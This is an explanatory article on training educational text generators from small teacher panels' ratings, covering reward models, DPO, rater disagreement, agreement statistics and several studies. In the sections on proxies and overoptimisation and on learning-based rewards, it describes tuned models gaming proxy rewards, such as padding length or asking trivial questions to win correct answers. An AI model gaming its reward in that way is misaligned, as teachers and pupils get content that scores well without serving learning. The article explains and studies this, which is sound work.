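# Training a content generator on ratings from a small panel of teachers: disagreement, proxy goals and overoptimisation

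## How teachers' ratings become a training signal

A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Companies use such models to write teaching material, such as explanations, quiz questions, feedback on pupils' work and lesson plans. A product team that wants better material can ask a few teachers to score what the model writes, then tune the model, which means adjusting it so that text resembling the high-scoring text becomes more probable. The model is called the generator, and the teachers, usually between three and fifteen people, are called the teacher panel.

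The best-known method for turning teachers' ratings into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and in RLHF that reward comes from a model of people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual reason for relying on judgements, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For example, a teacher can read two explanations of a fraction error and pick the better one, even though nobody has a formula for what makes such an explanation good.

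The team samples outputs from the generator, has the teachers rate them, and turns the ratings into comparisons. It then fits a second model to predict the comparisons and tunes the generator to produce outputs that this model scores highly. The teachers rate the tuned generator's outputs, and the cycle repeats.

### Four teachers and 600 explanations

A team might have a product that explains pupils' fraction errors. When a pupil adds the tops and bottoms separately and writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, for example, the generator has to explain what went wrong. The team collects 300 errors of this kind and uses each as a prompt, the text the generator responds to. The team has the generator write two explanations for each prompt, 600 in all, which can differ because it picks its words partly at random. Four teachers score every explanation from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without conferring, which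 produces 2,400 ratings. At two minutes a rating, each teacher works for 20 hours.

Most tuning methods work from comparisons, so the team converts the ratings into preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one the panel rated higher. Two explanations for each of 300 prompts yield up to 300 pairs. Pairing within a prompt controls for the prompt's difficulty. Otherwise, a mediocre explanation of an easy error might beat a good explanation of a hard one. It also removes some of the effect of differences in strictness between teachers. If one of the four marks everything a point lower, both explanations' averages fall by a quarter of a point and the same one still ranks higher.

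The team could get more pairs from 600 explanations by writing four for each of 150 prompts. That gives six pairs per prompt, or 900 in total. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, ranking four to nine outputs per prompt. Lambert notes that comparisons sharing a prompt are highly correlated, and that a model overfits if it is trained on them as separate examples. So these 900 pairs hold less than three times as much information as 300 pairs from different prompts.

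### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward. Engineers usually build it from a language model that already follows instructions, adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text into a single score. They then train it on the preference pairs, using a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model. If explanation *i* has reward $r_i$ and explanation *j* has reward $r_j$, the probability that a judge picks *i* is

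$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

When two explanations have equal rewards, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that a judge would pick the higher-scoring explanation 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. A reward of 3.2 therefore does not correspond to 3.2 on the teachers' scale, and a reward gap of 1 is not one rating point.

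Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt *x* with a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A reward model that scores the two explanations equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the chosen explanation 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

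Converting ratings to pairs discards the strength of the preference. A pair in which the panel averaged 5 against 1 enters the loss exactly as a pair with 3.75 against 3.5 does. Lambert describes how Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep this information by subtracting a margin inside the loss, so that the scores for outputs rated 5 and 2 had to be further apart than those for outputs rated 4 and 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing returns at larger scale. That is weak evidence about a data set of 300 pairs, where each pair has more influence on the result. Reducing the ratings to a winner and a loser remains the common practice.

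### Ties and split votes

Four invented pairs from the fraction example show how much depends on the rule for combining teachers.

| Pair | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Average A | Average B | Teachers favouring A / B / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Tie | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Even split | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 2 / 2 / 0 |
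| Lopsided split | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2 / 2 / 0 |

The clear win becomes a preference pair with A as the winner. The tie doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which has only two outcomes, with probabilities that add up to one. The simplest option is to drop the pair. The team could also pick a winner at random, as *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does for exact ties. That study had up to 300,000 comparisons, enough to average out the random choices, but 300 comparisons would be too few. Some modified methods can use ties directly, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) proposes one for a tuning method discussed below.

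Ties are fairly common on a five-point scale. As a rough illustration, if teachers used only 3, 4 and 5, equally often, and every rating were independent, a single teacher would give both items in a pair the same rating a third of the time. Averaging four teachers' ratings would reduce ties to about 17%, leaving about 50 of the 300 prompts without a usable pair.

The even split also has equal averages, so a team that drops ties will drop it too. In the data it looks the same as the pair on which all four teachers were indifferent, even though every teacher had a definite view. The lopsided split is arguably worse, because the averages show no sign of the disagreement. A wins by a full point, although only half the panel preferred it, because those two teachers spread their ratings further apart than the other two did. If each teacher's preference counted as one vote, the result would be a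 two-two tie.

A third option is to enter one comparison for each teacher, which gives up to 1,200 comparisons from the same 300 pairs. A two-to-two split pulls the reward gap towards zero, where the formula gives 50%. A three-to-one split, taken on its own, pulls it towards $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, where the formula gives 75%. This keeps the disagreement in the training signal, but only as a smaller gap. The reward model still returns one number per explanation, so it cannot represent that two teachers want a worked answer and two want a guiding question.

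### Tuning the generator

With a reward model in hand, the team can score any number of new explanations without asking a teacher. RLHF proper has the generator write explanations, scores them, and changes the generator's weights (its internal parameters) so that high-reward text becomes more probable. The objective also contains a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

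Here $\pi$ is the generator during tuning and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned generator's outputs have moved from the original's. It is the average, over text the tuned generator writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable that text is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing into a single high-reward answer.

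The exact solution of this objective multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so a smaller $\beta$ magnifies differences in reward. Suppose the original generator was equally likely to write two explanations, and their rewards differ by 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference. At $\beta = 1$ the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, which makes the choice between them nearly certain. For explanations of 100 tokens (word pieces), this takes an average shift of only about 10% per token.

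Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do away with the separate reward model. If the ideal generator follows from the reward, then the reward can equally be read off from the generator: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the generator on the pairs themselves:

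$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss compares how much more probable the chosen explanation has become since tuning began with how much more probable the rejected one has become, and training widens the difference. Pairs that the generator currently orders wrongly get more weight. Because the loss depends only on the difference, both probabilities can fall, and Lambert points out that in practice they often do, with the rejected one falling further. Some probability must then go to explanations that no teacher has rated. He also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but he still advises most practitioners to start with DPO-type methods because they are much simpler to run.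 DPO still has the difficulty of standing in for teachers, because it also fits a reward to 300 pairs, although that reward is now part of the generator.

A team can also use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The generator writes n explanations for a pupil's error, the reward model scores them, and the pupil sees the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation per explanation, and the team can switch it off at any time. It is still a form of optimisation, and choosing the best of eight moves the output away from the original generator by a KL divergence of at most $\log 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2.

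### Going round again

After tuning, the generator writes differently, so the first 2,400 ratings apply to text that it may no longer produce. Lambert therefore considers fresh data from the current model (on-policy data) important, while conceding that the evidence for it is poorly documented. Commercial labs buy preference data in weekly batches for this reason. Developers of a school product need another 20 hours from each teacher, or a way to collect judgements during normal work.

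Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, took the second route in a university probability course, which had about 300 students and more than ten teaching assistants each time it ran. For each student answer they marked, assistants saw two suggested pieces of feedback and could choose one, edit one or write their own. A suggestion chosen unchanged counted as better than the other one. Edited or new text counted as better than both suggestions, which made two preference pairs. After each assignment, the researchers ran DPO on the new pairs, 1,408 examples on average, and used the tuned generator for the next assignment.

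In a blind comparison, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred the tuned generator's feedback 56.8% of the time and that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 40.2% of the time. In the remaining 3%, they found neither fit for students. So a modest number of real teaching judgements shifted the generator towards what the staff liked. The pairs differed somewhat from those in the fraction example, because assistants wrote their own feedback for 71.2% of answers on the first assignment. By the pairing rule, this implies that more than four in five of the resulting pairs had a human-written winner. The generator was therefore learning to write like the assistants at least as much as it was learning which of its own drafts they favoured. Only one assistant graded each problem, so one person's view determined which feedback counted as better.

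### History, and how rewards look in 2026

In 2017 researchers trained programs to play Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play, and by 2019 others had applied the idea to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, using human-labelled comparisons of outputs as the reward signal. OpenAI credited the same method when it released ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT reward model used 33,000 prompts, roughly a hundred times as many as the four-teacher example has. DPO followed in May 2023 and spread after developers found suitable training settings for it later that year.

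Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use verifiable rewards: a program checks whether the answer is right. Where no check exists, they often turn to an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, and increasingly give it a rubric with criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and of one AI preference at less than a cent. Several recent recipes train separate specialist models with rewards suited to each field and then merge their skills into one model by distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others. (The literature calls the specialists "teachers", which has nothing to do with schools.)

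An explanation of a fraction error falls between these categories. A program can check that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 5/6, but not whether the pupil will understand why. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the substitutes that researchers have tried when training AI tutors: preferences generated by a language model, a predicted probability that the pupil gets the next question right, simulated pupils, and rewards that add up several educational criteria. Each of these depends on another model being right about pupils or about teaching. A panel of real teachers avoids that dependence, which is a large part of its appeal.

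### Three quantities and three gaps

A recorded rating, the panel's judgement and the target are three different things. A recorded rating is the number that one teacher entered, on one occasion, for one explanation. The panel's judgement is the average rating that an unlimited number of similar teachers would give if they all had unlimited time and read carefully. The target is what the team wants the content to achieve, for instance that pupils who read the explanation can add fractions correctly a week later. The ratings and the reward model are proxies, which are measurable scores used in place of the target.

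Rater error makes the recorded rating differ from the considered judgement. For example, a teacher on her 400th explanation might give a 3 where she would normally give a 4, or the panel might happen to include someone unusually fond of diagrams. More ratings and more teachers shrink this gap, and reliability is the measure of how small it is.

The target is wrong when teachers' considered judgement differs from what helps pupils learn. Suppose every teacher, given unlimited time, would prefer a polished explanation that works the sum through to 5/6, but pupils would learn more from one that makes them draw the two fractions first. More ratings would then only give a more precise measure of the wrong target. How well a score reflects the target is called its validity, and researchers check it less often than they might. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated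 the quality of the teaching and 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure learning, so their 56.8% is a finding about staff preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias compares people with AI judges, and four teachers from the same school could easily share a bias.

Optimisation has an effect only once the team starts selecting or tuning. If the longer explanation usually won in the 300 pairs because the longer ones happened to include the missing step, a reward model can fit those pairs well by rewarding length. Tuning then makes explanations longer even after they include the step, so the reward keeps rising while quality does not. Random errors in the reward have a similar effect. If they vary as much as true quality does across eight explanations, and both follow a bell curve, on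 average half of the top-scoring explanation's apparent lead is error. Overoptimisation is tuning past the point where a higher proxy score still means more of the target.

Aouad and colleagues build this gap into their model of tuning. People's preferences follow a "gold" reward that nobody observes, the team optimises a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and beyond some KL divergence the gold reward stalls or falls. In their experiments a large reward model serves as the gold reward, which lets them measure the divergence exactly. This also means their gold reward corresponds to the raters' considered judgement. The set-up does not cover whether that judgement tracks what pupils learn, and a team could stay within a safe KL limit and still be tuning towards the wrong goal.

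## Five views of what a small teacher panel can support

Researchers who tune models on educators' judgements disagree about what the content is for, and therefore about whether it is enough to stay close to teachers' considered judgement. They also disagree about why two teachers rate the same explanation differently, and about whether a score that describes content well is safe to train on. Their papers contain five fairly distinct positions. Few researchers hold only one, and some papers support two, so it makes more sense to treat the positions as arguments than as groups of researchers.

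### The teaching team's preference as the goal

Woodrow and colleagues set out to solve what they call the Feedback Alignment Challenge, which is to make a model's feedback match the preferences of particular teachers. Each course has its own terminology, strictness in marking and way of explaining things, and correct feedback can still clash with all of them. On this view, the people who teach the course decide what fits it. If they prefer "nice use of the complement rule" to "good job", the first is the right feedback for the course, because there is no further standard by which their preference could be wrong. Their ratings are therefore valid almost by definition, although validity is usually the hardest thing to establish about a rating.

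By the same reasoning, a few people could be enough. Four teachers are a tiny sample of all maths teachers, but they are two thirds of a department of six. If the target is the department's average view, the sampling error from asking only four members is about 40% smaller than if the same four represented a very large profession. If all six take part, there is no sampling error. Each teacher's ratings will still vary from day to day, but collecting more ratings from the same people can average out that variation.

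Woodrow and colleagues also consider the course assistants' choices a more authentic signal than the GPT-4 preferences on which earlier researchers had trained feedback models, because the assistants were choosing text that a student would actually receive. A careless choice while marking sends bad feedback to a student, which gives assistants a reason to take care that they would lack in a separate rating exercise.

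### What happened in the probability course

Woodrow and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to imitate assistants' past feedback (supervised fine-tuning). They used this model for the first assignment. Each later round of DPO took about seven hours on three GPUs.

Of the two suggestions an assistant saw, one came from the tuned Llama and the other from GPT-4o. In a separate, earlier step, GPT-4o also identified what was right or wrong in the student's answer before Llama wrote its response. The assistants' preferences could therefore change how Llama wrote about a mistake, but had little effect on whether the system found it.

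| Assignment | Assistants wrote their own | Chose Llama's suggestion | Chose GPT-4o's suggestion | Llama's share of the chosen suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation only) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

(The table omits the fourth assignment, where a bug hid students' equations from the models and only two problems produced data.)

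Llama lost to GPT-4o before preference training and beat it in each later round shown here, though only narrowly in the third. This is weak evidence of steady improvement, because each assignment had new problems and the graders' personal tastes could have affected the figures. The column for the assistants' own writing is a problem for anyone who takes staff preference as the standard, because on the last assignment, after several rounds of tuning, the staff still rejected both suggestions more than half the time.

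The blind comparison removes most of these complications. Each of the ten evaluators judged 60 pairs of feedback, 20 for each of three problems. Each pair compared GPT-4o with either the DPO-tuned Llama or the imitation model. Evaluators preferred the DPO-tuned model to GPT-4o by 56.8% to 40.2%. The split is 59% to 41% if we exclude the cases where they wanted neither, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007) but modest. It is still impressive that a model small enough to run on a university's own machines came out ahead.

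The evaluators also scored each piece of feedback from 1 to 5 for insightfulness. The DPO-tuned model averaged 3.13, the imitation model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79. The comparison with the imitation model is the most useful for judging what the preference data added, because both models started from the same Llama model. But the assistants themselves wrote most of the winning texts in that data, and those examples alone may have produced the gain. The study did not test this by training another model only to imitate them.

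This evidence gives only limited support even to the claim about preference. Each problem had one grader and each assignment had two to four problems, so each training round drew on at most four of the course's 13 or 15 assistants. The data therefore can't show whether the generator was learning a preference the staff shared or one person's taste on combinatorics and another's on bootstrapping. The ten evaluators worked from a fixed set of student answers, but Woodrow and colleagues don't report how often the evaluators agreed. As course staff, the evaluators are the right people to judge whether feedback fits the course, but their judgments are poor evidence of what teachers elsewhere would think.

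The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the feedback, using a rubric that scores several qualities from 0 to 1. The tuned model did best on correctness (0.932, against 0.862 for GPT-4o and 0.852 for the assistants' own feedback) and on positive tone. It did worst on suggestions for improvement, scoring 0.163, against 0.229 for GPT-4o and 0.321 for the assistants. The staff preferred a generator that scored about half as well as they did on this measure. Yet the blind evaluators who preferred the tuned model often praised its actionable suggestions, so perhaps the AI judge and the staff counted different things as suggestions. The researchers give no such score for the imitation model, so the preference training may not have caused the shortfall.

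If suggestions help students improve, then what staff prefer differs here from what helps students learn. The study can't show whether suggestions help, because it measured no student outcomes, not even whether students read the feedback or revised their work. Woodrow and colleagues ask for future studies of learning, so they do not claim that staff preference is all that matters.

Treating teachers' preferences as final also raises a philosophical problem. Teachers mostly prefer one piece of feedback to another because they believe it will help the student more. A teacher who found out that her favourite kind of explanation left pupils no better at fractions would probably stop preferring it. Preferences about terminology and tone are less open to this kind of correction, so staff preference seems a reasonable goal for how feedback should sound in a given course, but a much less secure one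 for how to teach fractions.

### Ratings as an instrument that needs repair

Machine learning practitioners usually treat differences between raters as noise and average the ratings. If raters' errors are independent, the average of four teachers' ratings has half the random error of a single teacher's rating. On this view, a team whose panel disagrees should recruit more teachers, train them on shared examples and define its rating scale more carefully.

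The case for better definitions is clearest in the work of Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) on *EduAlign*, a method for tuning educational models to be helpful, personalised and creative. They point out that "personalised" means different things in different settings. In an explanation for a primary school pupil it can mean language suited to the child's age, and in a secondary school exercise it can mean guidance that matches what the pupil already knows. Two teachers who score "personalisation" from 1 to 5 without further guidance might be judging different qualities, and their disagreement would then come from a flaw in the rating form.

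Song and colleagues therefore wrote separate rubrics for 330 combinations of subject, grade band and type of task, starting from criteria they drew from interviews with experts. Each rubric breaks the three broad goals into smaller indicators, with descriptions of the scores and examples of good and bad answers. The rubrics then went through up to five rounds of revision. If nearly everything got the same score on an indicator, or the reasons given for its scores were muddled, its wording was clarified in the next round.

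The best argument for this approach is that it makes the diagnosis testable. If a clearer description leads raters to agree, the vague description was at least part of the problem, and the raters didn't have to change their views on teaching. The approach also suggests a good use for a small panel, which is to define the scale and check a sample of the scores. Expert ratings of every kind of task would be slow and expensive, as Song and colleagues note.

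Their system tests only part of the argument, however. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, scored them and revised the rubrics, while the experts were involved only at the beginning and when checking the results. The system therefore shows how a few experts' criteria can be applied to many outputs, but it offers little guidance on whether training teachers or adding more of them would make a panel more reliable.

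A rubric can also increase agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a study of AI-generated learning activities, found that a well-established quality rubric barely separated the systems, while practising teachers' comments showed a clear favourite. The teachers praised creativity and a ready-made worksheet, among other things, which the rubric may not have weighed fully. Raters might agree closely on rubric scores even if the rubric omits most of what they value.

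### Disagreement as a difference in standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that expert disagreement is mainly noise. Three psychiatrists rated AI responses to people describing mental health problems, and their ratings agreed poorly even with a detailed rubric. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent way of judging. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone, another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits and take account of the user's culture.

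Their central argument is that an average of such ratings may represent nobody's judgement. An invented case from the fraction product shows how this could happen. One teacher wants explanations to work the sum through, and gives 5 to a worked answer and 1 to a guiding question. Her colleague wants pupils to do the work and gives the reverse. A third explanation, which asks half a question and then answers it, gets 4 from one and 3 from the other. The averages are 3, 3 and 3.5, so a generator tuned on them learns to write the third kind, which neither teacher would have chosen. Adding more teachers who split the same way would make the 3.5 more precise without resolving the disagreement.

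Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that more rater training would have solved their problem. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes going over the scale and discussing practice ratings, and longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but disagreed about what an AI ought to do, so full agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible clinical position. Finally, discussing a disagreement until it is settled makes sense only if there is a correct answer to find, and one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response."

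The third reason applies least well to teaching. A test of whether pupils can add fractions a week later is much closer to a blood test than anything the psychiatrists had. Two teachers who disagree about guiding questions may disagree partly about which explanation leaves more pupils able to do the next sum, and evidence could show that one of them is wrong. They may also disagree about values that test scores can't settle, such as how much confusion is acceptable along the way.

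Education researchers have made similar claims about their own raters, usually on thinner evidence. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* attributes low expert agreement to differences in teaching style, classroom context and priorities. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on AI evaluations of school science materials, traces experts' agreement and disagreement to "underlying epistemic orientations", or assumptions about what counts as good knowledge and evidence. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that English teachers who disagreed about feedback sometimes confirmed their original ratings on review and gave reasons for them. This evidence is suggestive, but people can easily find reasons for a rating after giving it.

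Averaging isn't always a mistake, even if the standards differ. A school that sends every pupil the same kind of explanation has to choose one, and a compromise might be the fairest choice. Jafari and colleagues object that when ratings are averaged, this choice is made without anyone noticing. They describe aggregation as a policy choice, which implies that somebody should make it deliberately and be able to defend it.

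### Pupils' learning as the goal

A teacher who rates an explanation is predicting, usually implicitly, how it would affect a pupil. If the goal is learning, the rating is useful only as far as that prediction is right.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, make this argument about AI tutors. Developers had trained tutors to follow good teaching principles, but had not trained them to maximise what students learn. Scarlatos and colleagues wanted the student's response itself to supply the reward. For each possible tutor message they computed

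$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, $r$ is a rubric score from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They formed a preference pair when two messages differed by more than 0.1, then trained a model with DPO.

The rubric is included because a student's next answer is also an imperfect target. Suppose a pupil is stuck on 1/2 + 1/3. A tutor that asks "What is 2 + 3?" might get a correct answer with probability 0.95 but score only 0.3 on the rubric. Asking how to give both fractions the same bottom number might get a correct answer with probability 0.6 and score 0.9 on the rubric. With $\lambda = 1$, the trivial question scores higher, at 0.95 against 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the default setting that Scarlatos and colleagues used, the better question scores higher, at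 0.75 against 0.625.

So even researchers who put learning first still use judgements of teaching quality. Scarlatos and colleagues also had no real students. A model supplied every value of $y$, which they call the most significant limitation of their work. As part of their final check, they asked two university students to rate the tutor's messages. *StudentSim* (2026) similarly rewards tutors through simulated students built on real learners' behaviour, then has expert raters judge the tutors as part of its final check.

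In a large English course, Coyne and colleagues found that teachers' ratings of AI feedback did not significantly track which comments students liked. They conclude that expert ratings alone may miss what makes feedback usable for a learner. Their finding supports at most part of this argument, because students can like feedback that teaches them nothing, and the study did not measure learning gains.

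Learning can be measured directly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms of LearnLM, Google's family of models for education, that measured whether pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly. Such measures have a drawback as training rewards. Adak and colleagues note that rewards attached to each turn of a tutoring conversation are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisy, because a pupil who fails a question a week later might have had a bad explanation or might have slept badly.

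*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons of human and AI tutors for looking only at final learning gains and ignoring the qualities that could have produced them. If one version of the fraction product raises scores and another doesn't, the test scores show the team which version to ship but not what to change next. Four teachers who read the explanations might be able to identify those changes.

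### A good measure that is unsafe to train on

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, sum up their position as "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". They present this as an educational version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Researchers validate a score by comparing it with other evidence about existing content. Tuning a generator to score as highly as possible produces new content that may be unlike anything in the validation sample, so even good validation evidence may not apply to it.

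What they add is a reason to expect trouble even when every individual score is right. They asked models to plan sequences of five learning activities, and built an index from theories of learning to score how well each activity suited the learner. In simplified form, the score of a plan is

$$S(a_1,\dots,a_5) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} f(a_t, c),$$

where $f$ scores one activity $a_t$ and $c$ describes the learner. The description stays the same from the first activity to the last, and no part of the formula connects one activity with another. If any activity in the plan scores below the best available one, swapping it for the best one raises the total. The highest-scoring plan is therefore the best activity, five times over.

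For instance, if guided practice scores 0.8 for a pupil, an explanation 0.6 and a discussion 0.5, a plan with one explanation, one discussion and three rounds of practice averages 0.70, while five rounds of practice average 0.80. More accurate values would not remove the problem, because some activity will always score highest for a learner who never changes. When the researchers trained a model on plans that maximised their index, the model did repeat activities in this way, and educators rated its plans lower even though the index had risen.

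The index did not come from teachers' ratings, so the application to a teacher panel is an inference, though a fairly small one. Teachers who rate explanations one at a time might all rate one that uses a pizza highly, and their ratings would not penalise using pizza in twelve explanations in a row. A reward model trained on those ratings also scores explanations one at a time, so the repetition would become apparent only when someone looked at what a single pupil receives over a month.

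It is less clear how close ordinary tuning would bring a generator to such an extreme. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz say that the failure does not depend on a powerful optimiser. The location of the maximum does not depend on the optimiser, but they built their training examples to sit exactly there. A generator tuned lightly, with a strong KL penalty, might learn some of what the score rewards and stop well before it repeats itself.

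### Where the views part

Several of these positions are compatible. A team can take staff preference as its goal and still worry about overoptimisation, because a reward fitted to one assignment's pairs is only an estimate of what the staff prefer. A team can also repair its measurements and respect different standards if it treats each criterion separately. Jafari and colleagues accept ordinary averaging wherever raters agree well enough. In the fraction product, teachers might agree well enough on whether the arithmetic is correct but not on how soon to reveal the answer. People who care about learning also have good reason to want reliable ratings, since a rating that changes with the teacher's mood can't be a good forecast of learning.

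Staff preference is hardest to sustain as the goal when the staff disagree deeply. A few members then have no single preference to represent, and what the generator learns depends on which four people sit on the panel. The design of the probability course could not have revealed this problem.

The views differ partly on whether disagreement between teachers is error. Low agreement alone can't settle this, because careless raters and principled ones can produce the same figure. It helps to have each teacher rate the same explanations again a month later. If her new ratings differ from her first ones as much as they differ from her colleagues', most of the disagreement is probably error. If she repeats her own ratings closely and still differs from the others, collecting more ratings won't make the panel agree. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated each response only once,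 so the study lacks this comparison, but one rater was consistently stricter on some criteria, which is hard to attribute to carelessness.

The choice of target depends partly on what a company decides to offer, not only on evidence. The target is staff preference if the company promises feedback in the department's own voice, and learning if it promises better results in fractions. Evidence can show how much the explanations teachers prefer differ from those that pupils learn most from. If they are the same explanations, the choice makes little practical difference, and a small panel becomes much more valuable.

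How strongly the team optimises the score matters, whatever the target. If the team uses the panel's ratings to choose between two versions of a prompt, it is choosing between things that people have already read. Showing each pupil the better of two drafts shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 0.2. Repeated rounds of DPO can move the generator much further, to text that no teacher has seen. Ratings from the same four teachers might therefore be good enough for choosing a prompt but unsafe for repeated DPO.

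## How much a few teachers agree, and what averaging can repair

Teachers on real panels agree partly, and how much they agree determines how many of the team's preference pairs have the right winner. If four teachers' scores for the same 600 explanations had nothing in common, no tuning method could find a shared preference in them. Averaging the scores removes some of the disagreement, and a simple formula gives the number of teachers needed.

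### Measuring agreement

The percentage of outputs on which two teachers agree can mislead, because teachers who approve most explanations will often agree by luck. Suppose two teachers each pass 70 of 100 explanations and give the same verdict on 80. If they had passed explanations at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$ and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

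$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58} = 0.52.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when teachers agree less often than chance would predict. It applies to two raters. A weighted version gives partial credit when two ratings are close on an ordered scale, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

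$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers usually measure disagreement as the squared difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give 1, and scores of 5 and 2 give 9. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits panels where not every teacher rates every output.

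The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between outputs. It has no separate term for chance, but random ratings give a value near zero because two ratings of the same output are then no more alike than ratings of different outputs. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, and in whether they describe a single rater or the panel's average. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports values from 0.586 to 0.957 for people scoring students' answers, using a version that ignores strictness and describes the average. If three people scored each answer, a value of 0.586 for their average corresponds to 0.32 for a single rater.

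By a common convention, a kappa below 0.4 is poor and one above 0.6 is substantial. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modernizing Ground Truth* against using such cut-offs mechanically in education. Two people counting the words a pupil spoke should agree almost perfectly, but experts judging a tutor's hint have to interpret it, and one might see good support where another sees the tutor giving away the answer.

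### Where the differences come from

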